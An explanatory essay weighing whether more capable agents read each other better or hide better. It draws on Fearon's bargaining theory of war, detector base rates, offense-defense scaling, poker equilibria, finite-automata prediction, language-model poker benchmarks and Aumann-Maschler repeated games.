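# Modeling Versus Concealment: Whether More Capable Agents Read Each Other Better or Hide Better

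## What would it mean for modeling or concealment to win?

Governments, generals, negotiators and poker players have to guess what others can do and intend to do, and those others often want them to guess wrong. Modeling means inferring another agent's capabilities, intentions or next move from what can be observed. Its tools include espionage, satellite photography and lie detection. Concealment means preventing that inference by hiding true signs, showing false ones or acting unpredictably, through methods such as camouflage, encryption and bluffing. An agent can be a person, a state, an animal or a piece of software.

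The contest between modeling and concealment matters most where misjudging a rival can lead to a fight. Some wars have started because one side misjudged the other's strength or determination. More capable agents might stop making such mistakes because they would see through bluffs and find hidden strengths, or they might keep making them because their rivals would have become better at hiding. Political science has a standard account of how these misjudgments lead to war, which helps in assessing which outcome is more likely.

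### Why rational sides may still fight

Because war is destructive, two sides that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that result beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the failure of rational leaders to reach such agreements as the central puzzle about war. Suppose side A would win with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of the prize. If neither side enjoys gambling, then any peaceful split that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both than fighting. The costs of war guarantee that such a range exists.

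Fearon accepts two main answers. The first is that one side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem. A rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its neighbor once it has grown stronger, so the neighbor may prefer to attack now. In Fearon's treatment of preventive war, the two sides understand each other perfectly and fight anyway, so some wars would still happen even if modeling won completely.

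Private information alone does not explain much, because both sides would gain from telling each other the truth and finding the bargain. But each side also has a reason to mislead, since seeming stronger or more determined gets it a better bargain. Fearon shows in a simple model that announcements with no consequences of their own do not change the risk of war, because a weak side would say whatever a strong side says and the listener would learn nothing.

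The crisis of July 1914 illustrates the problem. Fearon recounts that on 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but a bluffing Russia would have given the same one, and it had little effect in Berlin. Three days before the warning, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

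Words become believable when they come with an action that a weaker or less determined side would not want to take, such as mobilizing troops. But the most convincing actions often make war more likely.

Sometimes a side has the opposite incentive and hides its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The two probabilities add up to more than one, which leaves less room for a deal, and Russia refused to compromise. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not share this knowledge because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

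### A worked example

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A would win a war with probability 0.5 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. A weak A therefore expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war and a strong A expects 70 − 10 = 60, and each accepts any offer at least that good. B makes one final offer without knowing whether A is weak or strong.

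| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A accepts, B keeps 60 | A fights, B expects 30 − 10 = 20 |
| 60 | A accepts, B keeps 40 | A accepts, B keeps 40 |

Offering 60 is safe and leaves B with 40. Offering 40 is a gamble. If *q* is B's probability that A is strong, the gamble is worth 60(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 60 − 40*q*, which is more than 40 whenever *q* is below 0.5. So a B that thinks A is less than 50% likely to be strong offers 40, and war follows whenever A is strong. Neither side has made a mistake in reasoning, since B knows the risk and takes it because the low offer gives B more on average.

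The example also makes sense of an objection to Fearon. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, private information creates a risk of war, but whether war occurs depends on which A happens to be bargaining.

Now give B a perfect detector. It offers 40 to a weak A and 60 to a strong one, and there is never a war. At *q* = 0.3, B's average take rises from 48 to 54. A gains nothing, since each type still ends up with exactly what war would have given it, so the whole saving goes to B. (This is because B makes the only offer. With some haggling A would presumably get a share.)

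A perfect disguise leaves B with only its initial belief. If that belief is below 0.5, the full risk of war remains. If it is above 0.5, B plays safe and offers 60 to everybody, so there is no war and a weak A gets 20 more than it could have got by fighting. In that case, a perfect detector would save B that 20 but would not prevent any war.

### Capability and intention

A's secret in this example was its strength, but it could also have been its willingness to fight. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and Fearon points out that they can also begin when the nations agree. Suppose A wins half the time whether it is reluctant or determined, but war costs a reluctant A 30 and a determined A only 10. A reluctant A accepts an offer of 20, while a determined A needs 40. B expects 40 from war, and keeps 80 if A accepts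 the low offer or 60 if A accepts the high one. The threshold is the same as before, so B gambles on the low offer whenever it thinks A is less than 50% likely to be determined.

An agent's capability, or what it can do, and its intention, or what it plans to do, pose rather different problems for an observer. Much of a state's capability consists of objects that take time to build and that someone can count. Determination can't be counted this way, and a leader can gain or lose it in an afternoon. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much a state's visible capabilities reveal about its intentions. As Blagden (2021) describes the dispute in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, defensive realists, who think that states mainly seek security, see some possibility of inferring intent from the forces a state chooses to build. Offensive realists, who expect states to seek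 power, call this hope doomed and point to the incentives that aggressors have. If the offensive realists are right, modeling could win completely on capability and war would still be quite possible.

### What an imperfect detector does

Real detectors catch some deceptions and miss others, and they also raise false alarms by flagging things that are genuine. Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold for flagging. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

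The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random genuine one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, the share of cases that are deceptive, which often matters more than the quality of the detector.

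A detector that flags 90% of bluffs and 10% of honest claims has an AUROC of 0.90. If 1,000 rivals all claim to be strong and 200 of them are bluffing, it flags 180 bluffs and 80 honest claims, so 69% of its flags are right. If only 50 are bluffing, the same detector flags 45 bluffs and 95 honest claims, so 32% of its flags are right.

These numbers apply directly to the bargaining example. Each rival takes the role of A, and B uses the flags as well as it can.

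| Bluffers among 1,000 | Share of flags that are right | Wars without the detector | Wars with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 69% | 0 | 80 |
| 700 | 95% | 300 | 30 |

With 50 bluffers, a rival the detector flags is still more likely to be strong than weak, so a sensible B ignores the flag and offers 60. If B took every flag as proof, it would start 95 wars. With 700 bluffers and no detector, B would offer everybody 40 and fight all 300 strong rivals. The detector cuts those 300 wars to 30, which is the effect optimists about modeling have in mind.

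In the middle row, the detector improves B's guesses and B is right to use it, but it also causes 80 wars. Without it, B would have offered 60 to every rival and had peace. With it, B offers 40 to the 260 flagged rivals, saving 20 on each of the 180 bluffers and losing 20 on each of the 80 wars, for a net gain of 2,000.

So "modeling wins" could mean that observers guess right more often, or that fewer fights come from wrong guesses, and one can happen without the other. Clifton makes a related point in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. If AGIs could disclose private facts and make binding promises perfectly, that might remove the conflicts that come from lacking those abilities, but small improvements in them could make matters worse.

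The table holds the share of bluffers fixed, which is an important simplification because a rival who expects scrutiny can bluff less often, or at random.

### The two positions

The case for modeling starts from Fearon's argument that hidden facts about strength and resolve cause some wars. If so, agents who can work out those facts will avoid those wars, and greater intelligence should make agents better at this. An observer may need only one inconsistent detail to detect a bluff, so the bluffer has to keep the whole false picture consistent.

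Soldiers have long made this argument about the battlefield. At the turn of the century, the American admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone," and a later essay in *Foreign Affairs* described a world turning into "one giant sensor." The hope goes further for software agents, because they might let others inspect them. DiGiovanni and Clifton have proved that, under certain conditions, agents that can read each other's workings can agree to disclose private information and avoid the waste of conflict.

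RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by the defense website War on the Rocks, quotes Owens's prediction of an all-seeing commander and disagrees with it. According to the commentary, two decades of progress in information technology had not brought such a commander any closer, and technologies of misdirection are winning. On this view, deception might be the most important military use of AI.

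The argument behind this is stronger than the failed forecast, since commanders can see far more than they used to without seeing everything. Whatever helps an agent model others also helps it model whoever is observing it. If A can predict which signs B will look at and what B will conclude from them, A can choose which signs to leave. Getting better at reading others therefore also makes A harder to read.

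Complexity may also make agents harder to read, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Clifton suggests that very advanced agents' willingness to fight could depend on factors that can't be summarized briefly, so a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems and humans and expects information failures to be especially likely between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, new ones can appear suddenly, and AIs and humans may analyze the same evidence differently. This is an argument that modeling will fail rather than that concealment will succeed, but either outcome leaves B equally uninformed.

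*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also lists private information among the main factors that could lead AI agents into miscoordination, deception and conflict. Specialists have not settled the military question either. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report to which the political scientist Zachary Burdette contributed, covers hiding versus finding as one of the four and offers only a preliminary assessment.

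### Three ways for capability to rise

People who disagree about whether modeling or concealment wins sometimes have different changes in mind. "Capability rises" might mean that one side improves while the other stays the same, that both improve equally, or that both go from a low level to a high one. In the last case, the level itself could matter even though neither side has pulled ahead.

If only one side improves, that side gains. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls it a trivial conclusion that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who does not, and warns that many organizations may be in that defender's position in computer security. Better modeling by one side need not bring peace. In 1904, Japan could read Russia far better than Russia could read Japan, and it used that knowledge to plan an attack.

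For the other cases, the most useful tool comes from the study of attack and defense. Scholars often express the "offense-defense balance" as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. This assumes that the ratio stays the same as spending grows, so $6 million would just overcome $2 million of defenses. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, drop that assumption and ask who gains when both sides invest more.

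Their clearest example concerns software flaws. An attacker and a defender both search a system that contains *N* flaws. The defender patches whatever it finds, and the attacker can exploit any flaw it finds that the defender missed. Suppose each unit of effort finds one flaw and the two search independently. If the attacker spends effort *A* and the defender spends effort *D* (neither larger than *N*), the attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the expected numbers of usable flaws are as follows.

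| Effort of each side | Usable flaws the attacker expects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has few flaws left to find. By contrast, if only the attacker goes from 5 to 10, its expected haul doubles from 2.5 to 5.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasion, where the attacker looks for thin points in a defensive line and the defender eventually has enough troops to hold all of it. In their example of the 1944 Normandy landings, a long disinformation campaign led the Germans to spread their forces over many plausible landing sites, which let the Allies outnumber them at the real ones. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible site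 more comfortably, and the deception would have helped the Allies less.

The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point and full cover at a point stops an attack there. Missile defense probably doesn't meet both conditions. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its missile, then on average two missiles get through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred. Growth on both sides therefore favors the attacker at every scale, unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

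*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts the value of asking which side the balance favors, because "balance" can refer to the temptation to attack, the damage done, or the difficulty of an attack, and because the task is to push it toward defense either way. That advice is reasonable in computer security, where most people want the defender to win, but it carries over less well to hiding and finding. In the bargaining example, exposing A's strength sometimes prevents a war and sometimes only takes money from a bluffer.

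Applying the scaling model here requires deciding which side is the defender, and that depends on the case. If an object must be in one of a limited number of places, the searcher is the defender because it can eventually cover them all, so growth on both sides should end up favoring modeling. The hider is the defender if a secret can be discovered only through a limited number of traces, since it can eventually erase them all, and the same growth should then end up favoring concealment. If new hiding places or traces keep appearing faster than anyone can deal with them, neither side reaches full coverage.

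The outcome also depends on whether the two sides notice the same things. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender gains when attacker and defender tend to find the same flaws, and suggest that automated tools might have this effect. By the same reasoning, a hider who is erasing traces would be best protected by having a copy of the observer's tools.

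## Can a good enough model of a bluffer see through the bluff?

The detector examples above held the share of bluffers fixed, but a real bluffer chooses how often to bluff and can leave each decision to chance. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, a plan that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the bluffer uses the right probabilities, an opponent gains nothing from knowing the exact strategy, because the opponent still can't tell which hand the bluffer holds. A very small version of poker shows why.

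### One bluffing game in full

A bettor and a caller compete for a pot of 1. The bettor looks at its hand, which wins half the time. The caller can't see that hand. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets 1, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1, and then the stronger hand takes everything.

The bettor should always bet a strong hand, since it wins 1 if the caller folds and 2 if the caller calls. Suppose the bettor also bluffs with half of its weak hands, and the caller calls half the time.

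In 100 hands the bettor then bets 75 times, 50 times with a strong hand and 25 times with a weak one, so after a bet the hand is strong with probability 2/3. Calling loses 1 against a strong hand and wins 2 against a weak one (the pot plus the bluffer's bet), so on average it gains 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. Folding also gains 0. Even a caller who knows the bettor's exact strategy therefore has no reason to prefer calling to folding, or folding to calling.

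The bettor is likewise indifferent with a weak hand, because a bluff wins 1 or loses 1 with equal chance and so averages zero, the same as checking. A strong hand comes up half the time and wins 1.5 on average, so the bettor's expected winnings are 0.75. If the hands were face up, the caller would fold to every strong hand and the bettor would win only 0.50 on average. Hiding the hand therefore gains the bettor 0.25 at the caller's expense.

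The caller does learn something about the bettor's hand. A check proves that it is weak, and a bet raises the chance that it is strong from 1/2 to 2/3. A caller who guesses "strong" after every bet and "weak" after every check is right 75% of the time, but can't make money from this. Both players still make what look like mistakes, although neither could do better. In 100 hands, the caller pays off about 25 strong hands and folds to about 12 bluffs. If calling stands for resisting a threat, two players who make no errors will still have confrontations that the caller regrets.

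### Why the guessing stops

It might seem that each player should try to stay one step ahead, guessing what the other guesses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows where this ends. It covers games with two players and finitely many strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If *E*(*p*, *q*) is the first player's expected take when the two use mixed strategies *p* and *q*, then

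max<sub>*p*</sub> min<sub>*q*</sub> *E*(*p*, *q*) = min<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*p*</sub> *E*(*p*, *q*).

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent gives its best reply; on the right, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player who picks the right mixture loses nothing by announcing it. In the worked game, both sides equal 0.75. The bettor can guarantee that much by bluffing with half its weak hands, and the caller can limit the bettor to that amount by calling half the time. These strategies form an equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its strategy alone.

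Harold Kuhn solved a slightly richer game in 1950. The deck has only a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in 1 and gets one card, and either may bet 1. When the first player checks, the second player's equilibrium strategy is to bet every king and one jack in three. A caller risks 1 to win 3 (the pot of 2 and the bet), so one bluff for every three strong bets makes calling and folding equally good. The first player has a range of equilibrium strategies, all of which lose an average of 1/18 per hand. At one end of the range, it never bluffs and hides its strength by never opening with a bet on a king.

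### What a mixed strategy leaves exposed

The equilibrium protects the bettor only from someone who knows the strategy but can't predict its random choices. Suppose the bettor tosses a coin before each hand to decide whether it will bluff if the hand is weak, and the caller can predict the toss. The caller then calls every bet if the toss means the bettor will bluff, and folds to every bet otherwise. The bettor's take falls to 0.50 in both cases, so it no longer gains anything from hiding its hand. People are poor at inventing random sequences, and a computer's "random" choices often come from a formula that anyone who knows its starting number can repeat.

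Physical tells, such as a shaking hand, are nearly as damaging. The detector from the earlier example flags 90% of bluffs and 10% of honest bets. If the caller has this detector and the bettor keeps bluffing with half its weak hands, the bettor's take falls from 0.75 to 0.35, which is less than it would make by playing face up. The bettor does best by bluffing with only one weak hand in 18, which brings in about 0.53. A fairly noisy clue about the current hand therefore helps the caller much more than perfect knowledge of the bettor's strategy.

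Randomizing doesn't protect facts that the other side can check by other means. A government can mix real threats with empty ones, but that won't hide missiles that a rival has photographed. Poker players also get new cards every hand, whereas a side that keeps acting on the same secret gradually reveals it.

The theorem does not apply to war, because war harms both sides. The logic of indifference still works in many such games, but a player is no longer guaranteed to be able to announce its strategy without loss.

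### Exploiting someone who bluffs too often

Many bluffers bluff too often or too rarely, and a model of them then helps their opponent. In the worked game, a caller who knows how often the bettor bluffs with weak hands can limit the bettor to the following results.

| Weak hands the bettor bluffs with | Chance that a bet is strong | Caller's best reply | Bettor's take |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Always fold | 0.50 |
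| One quarter | 80% | Always fold | 0.625 |
| Half | 67% | Either | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 57% | Always call | 0.625 |
| All | 50% | Always call | 0.50 |

A bettor who bluffs with every weak hand always bets, so its bets reveal nothing about its cards. It still does as badly as one who never bluffs, because the caller can profit from its strategy without knowing its hand.

The caller first has to learn the bettor's habits. If the bettor bluffs with three quarters of its weak hands, 43% of its bets are bluffs, compared with 33% at equilibrium. The caller would need to see the cards behind roughly a hundred bets to be fairly confident of the difference. Exploiting the extra bluffs is also risky. Always calling gains the caller 0.125 a hand over equilibrium, but if the bettor notices and stops bluffing, the bettor's average winnings rise to 1 a hand and the caller is 0.25 worse off than at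 equilibrium.

In larger games, exploiting an opponent's errors can gain a considerable amount. Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers often use for testing, has 288 situations in which a player may have to act. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) reports that, when each player puts in one chip to start, the best reply to a strongly flawed Leduc opponent gains 0.7 to 3.5 chips a hand over equilibrium play. Against opponents who made small errors across all their decisions, the best reply still gained 0.20 to 1.84 chips. These figures are upper limits, because they assume the exploiter knows the opponent's strategy exactly.

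### How much larger must a predictor be?

A player might follow a pattern too complicated for the opponent to work out, instead of randomizing each time. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asked how much more complex the opponent must be to exploit such a pattern. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next state depends on the current one and the opponent's last action. Each player picks an automaton, possibly at random, and the machines then play the same zero-sum game forever. Each player's payoff is their long-run average over the rounds.

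In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the predictor wins if the coins match. Its opponent, if limited to *n* states, can toss a coin *n* times beforehand, store the results and repeat them in a loop. Ben-Porath proved that the predictor's advantage from having more states shrinks to zero as *n* grows, provided its number of states is polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. His proof uses such loops, almost all of which look like fresh coin tosses to a predictor of that size.

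A predictor of size around *e*<sup>*cn* ln *n*</sup>, where *c* is a constant, can win completely. In Ben-Porath's construction, the predictor watches long enough to identify which *n*-state machine it faces, then plays the best reply to that machine.

Later work found the threshold more exactly. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that a predictor needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup> states to win nearly every round of matching pennies against an *n*-state opponent. A predictor with around 1.999<sup>*n*</sup> states does almost as well, so there is no sudden jump at the threshold. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) constructs a single machine of size 2<sup>*n*</sup> times a polynomial that beats every *n*-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds, and proves that no machine much smaller than 2<sup>*n*</sup> can do this. A predictor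 therefore needs about 10<sup>15</sup> states against a 50-state opponent, and each state added to the opponent doubles that number.

Counting states exaggerates this advantage for concealment, because a little memory allows a huge number of states. A device with 50 bits of memory can be in 2<sup>50</sup> different states, so the predictor needs only a little more than one bit of memory for each state of its opponent. A loop of a million coin tosses fits into 125 kilobytes, and anyone who records it can predict the next round. (Machines that react to the predictor's moves may take far longer to identify, and the theorems don't limit how long.) Fresh randomness protects a player however much memory the predictor has, but a long pattern is safe only from predictors with little memory.

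### Programs that play near equilibrium

In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta came close to the theoretical ideal in a game that people play. Their program, Cepheus, plays two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even an opponent who had a complete model of Cepheus's strategy, including its bluffs, and replied perfectly would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that begin each hand.

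In 2017, Libratus beat champion players at no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. It used over 15 million core-hours of computation, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). Libratus made "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026). The worked game suggests why overbets can be profitable. If the bettor can bet 2 into a pot of 1, it should bluff with two thirds of its weak hands, and the caller should call only a third of the time. The bettor's take then rises from 0.75 to 0.83.

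In 2019, Pluribus achieved superhuman play at poker tables with more than two players, where the minimax theorem's guarantee does not hold. Its success is evidence that near-equilibrium methods can work in games not covered by the theory that justifies them.

Stratego, a board wargame, involves far more hidden information than Texas hold'em. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10<sup>33</sup> possible ways, while a hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, came out of a project that cost millions of dollars, but the best humans still played better. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that surpassed the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

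In the main test, Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him extra for wins and draws. Only he could build a model of his opponent, which brings the test unusually close to the question of this section. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. In Barrage, a shorter variant with more bluffing, it won all four of its 50-game series against three two-time world champions.

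Twenty games are too few for a person to learn such a strategy in detail, so a program with millions of practice games might still find a weakness. Ataraxos won partly by estimating its opponents' hidden pieces, using a separate network trained on games against itself. Those estimates were good enough against human players even though the network hadn't trained on any particular player's games.

### Language models at the poker table

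General-purpose language models know a good deal of poker theory but don't randomize their play well. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 of them play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, their company's near-equilibrium program. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost 136, twice as much as a player who folds every hand.

When GPT-5.3 faced an opening bet, it re-raised with only its very best hands and called with almost all the rest, so an opponent could deduce from a re-raise that it held a very strong hand. It probably lost little by this in the test. Provost and colleagues distinguish between choosing an action that loses value against a perfect opponent and choosing sound actions with the wrong frequency. An opponent can profit from the second kind of error only by noticing it and adjusting, and GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust.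 Similarly, in the worked game, a bettor who never bluffs still takes 0.75 from a caller who keeps calling half the time. So the benchmark mostly measures the first kind of error, and an opponent that modeled GPT-5.3 would presumably win more.

Much of the ordinary bad play is easy to remove. At each decision, Li and colleagues gave the models rules that expert players had written for that kind of situation. GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 8.0.

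The same trouble with randomness occurs in other games. In Liar's Poker, players bid on how often a digit appears among everyone's hidden numbers. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), two language models bid deterministically from probability calculations and generally treated other players' bids as honest. A program trained for the game won 55% of 1,000 hands against one of them, OpenAI's o3.

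Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, examined single decisions by three small open models in Kuhn poker, Leduc and three other games. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where an equilibrium player would vary its action with the situation, the language model took the same action every time. These models ran with their built-in randomness switched off, and adding a little randomness made fully constant play much rarer.

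The models also stated what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or moves, but a good description of an opponent is of little use to a player who doesn't act on it. Even when the models' actions responded to the situation, those actions matched the stated belief only slightly better than chance for two models and slightly worse than chance for the third. Kingston and colleagues asked for the belief in a separate call, so a model may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated.

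*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em among ten language models, in matches of 100 hands. The models could study each other because they saw the full history of the match, including both players' cards after every hand, even when someone had folded. Their instructions were to play near equilibrium by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers replayed each series of deals with the seats swapped.

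GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of its nine opponents in 57% to 76% of matches. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 94.9. Grok 4 came third with a profit of 27.1, although it had a winning record against only three opponents. It made its money by winning heavily against those three, including 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. We would expect this if weak players offer far more to exploit than strong ones, but we can't tell from the win rates whether a winner read its opponents or just played better poker.

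Newer models have moved ahead, but not by much. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 28 models on poker matches up to October 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439 points, and GPT-5.2 has 363. On the paper's Elo scale, that gap means GPT-6 Astra should win about 61% of its matches against GPT-5.2.

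## What does it cost to act on a secret?

A government that has broken an enemy's code may keep that secret for years, whereas a poker player gets new cards every hand. The government has to act on what it knows to benefit from it, but each time it does, the enemy sees something that might give the secret away.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1960s. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) traces the theory to their reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Aumann and Maschler wanted a framework for repeated disarmament talks with the Soviet Union, in which each side could learn from the other's earlier moves.

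### One secret, many rounds

Two players play the same zero-sum game repeatedly. Before the first round, chance picks one of two versions of the game, state *a* or state *b*, and the state never changes. Only the informed player learns which it is. In each round the informed player picks a row, the observer picks a column, and the observer pays the informed player the number in that cell of the state's payment table. Both players see the row and column chosen, but the observer doesn't see the payments. Both know the table for each state and the probability *p* that chance picks *a*. They care only about the long-run average payment.

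The informed player can always ignore what it knows and play the same way in both states. The observer then learns nothing, and the players are in effect playing the average of the two versions of the game, weighted by *p*. The value of that average game is *u*(*p*).

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives three examples in which the states are equally likely (*p* = 1/2). In the first, which we can call the hiding game, the informed player does best to ignore its secret.

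| Hiding game | *a*, Left | *a*, Right | *b*, Left | *b*, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing rows by coin toss guarantees the informed player 1/4 a round forever, so *u*(1/2) = 1/4. Suppose it acts on the secret instead, playing Top in state *a* and Bottom in state *b*. In the first round the observer doesn't know which column to avoid, and the informed player earns 1/2 on average. From then on the observer knows the state and pays nothing. Acting on the secret therefore doubles the take for one round and loses 1/4 in every later round. (If both players know which round is the last, the informed player can hide until then and use the secret once, when it has no future to spoil.)

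The revealing game has the same shape with losses in place of gains.

| Revealing game | *a*, Left | *a*, Right | *b*, Left | *b*, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

An informed player who plays Top in *a* and Bottom in *b* never loses anything. The observer learns the state immediately but can't use that knowledge. If the informed player ignored the secret, they would lose 1/4 a round.

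In the last example, the observer has three columns to choose from.

| Three-column game | *a*, Left | *a*, Middle | *a*, Right | *b*, Left | *b*, Middle | *b*, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the observer knows the state, it plays Middle in *a* or Left in *b* and loses nothing, so fully revealing the state yields 0 in the long run. Fully hiding it also yields 0, because an observer who has learned nothing plays Right, where the gains and losses cancel out.

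The informed player can get 1 per round by revealing part of the secret. It picks a row at random at the start and plays that row forever. In state *a* it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in state *b* it swaps these probabilities. In 80 such games, 40 in each state, Top would come up on average 30 times in state *a* and 10 times in state *b*. An observer who sees Top therefore assigns state *a* a probability of 30/40, or 3/4, and one who sees Bottom assigns it 1/4.

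At a belief of 3/4, with the informed player always on Top, the observer loses an average of 4 × 3/4 = 3 by playing Left, 4 × 1/4 = 1 by playing Middle, and 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 by playing Right. The observer can't get its average loss below 1, and it learns nothing more from later rounds because the informed player repeats the same row. The same calculation with the states swapped gives 1 after Bottom.

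### The concave envelope

In the three-column game, the graph of *u*(*p*) is shaped like the letter M. It is 0 when *p* is 0, 1/2 or 1, and peaks at 1 when *p* is 1/4 or 3/4. A string stretched over the top of the M would run flat at height 1 between the two peaks. The string traces the concave envelope of *u*, written cav *u*(*p*), which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*.

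Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game to the informed player is cav *u*(*p*), the lowest concave curve that never falls below *u*(*p*). Here *p* is the probability the uninformed player initially gives to the first of two possible states, and *u*(*p*) is the average payoff the informed player can guarantee without using the secret. In the hiding game, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) is already concave, so cav *u*(*p*) equals *u*(*p*) and hiding is best. In the revealing game, *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) is convex, so cav *u*(*p*) is the straight line joining its endpoints, which is 0 for every *p*, and the informed player achieves this value by revealing the secret.

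The informed player can reach the string because it can send the observer's belief to any set of points that average to the starting belief. They must average to it because an observer who knows the strategy can be wrong in a particular case but not misled on average. To bring the belief to *q* with overall probability *λ*, the informed player sends a signal with probability *λq*/*p* in state *a* and *λ*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) in state *b*. Setting *p* = 1/2, *λ* = 1/2 and *q* = 3/4 gives the probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 for Top.

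The informed player needs to reveal information only once, at the start. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends this result to many other ways of scoring an endless game. In some of them, however, the highest payoff the informed player can guarantee is below the lowest payoff the observer can hold it to.

### How fast the advantage fades

In a game of *T* rounds the informed player can do somewhat better than cav *u*(*p*), because it can use up its secret before the end. With two equally likely states, Renault's bound on its average take is

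cav *u*(1/2) + *M*/√*T*,

where *M* is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring signs. For the hiding game *M* = 1, so private information can add at most 0.1 a round over 100 rounds, and at most 0.01 over 10,000.

The informed player can beat *u* at the observer's current belief only by playing differently in the two states, which moves the belief. The belief can't keep moving much, since the expected squares of all its moves add up to at most *p*(1 − *p*), or 1/4 here. If the moves are spread evenly over *T* rounds, each can be at most about 1/(2√*T*).

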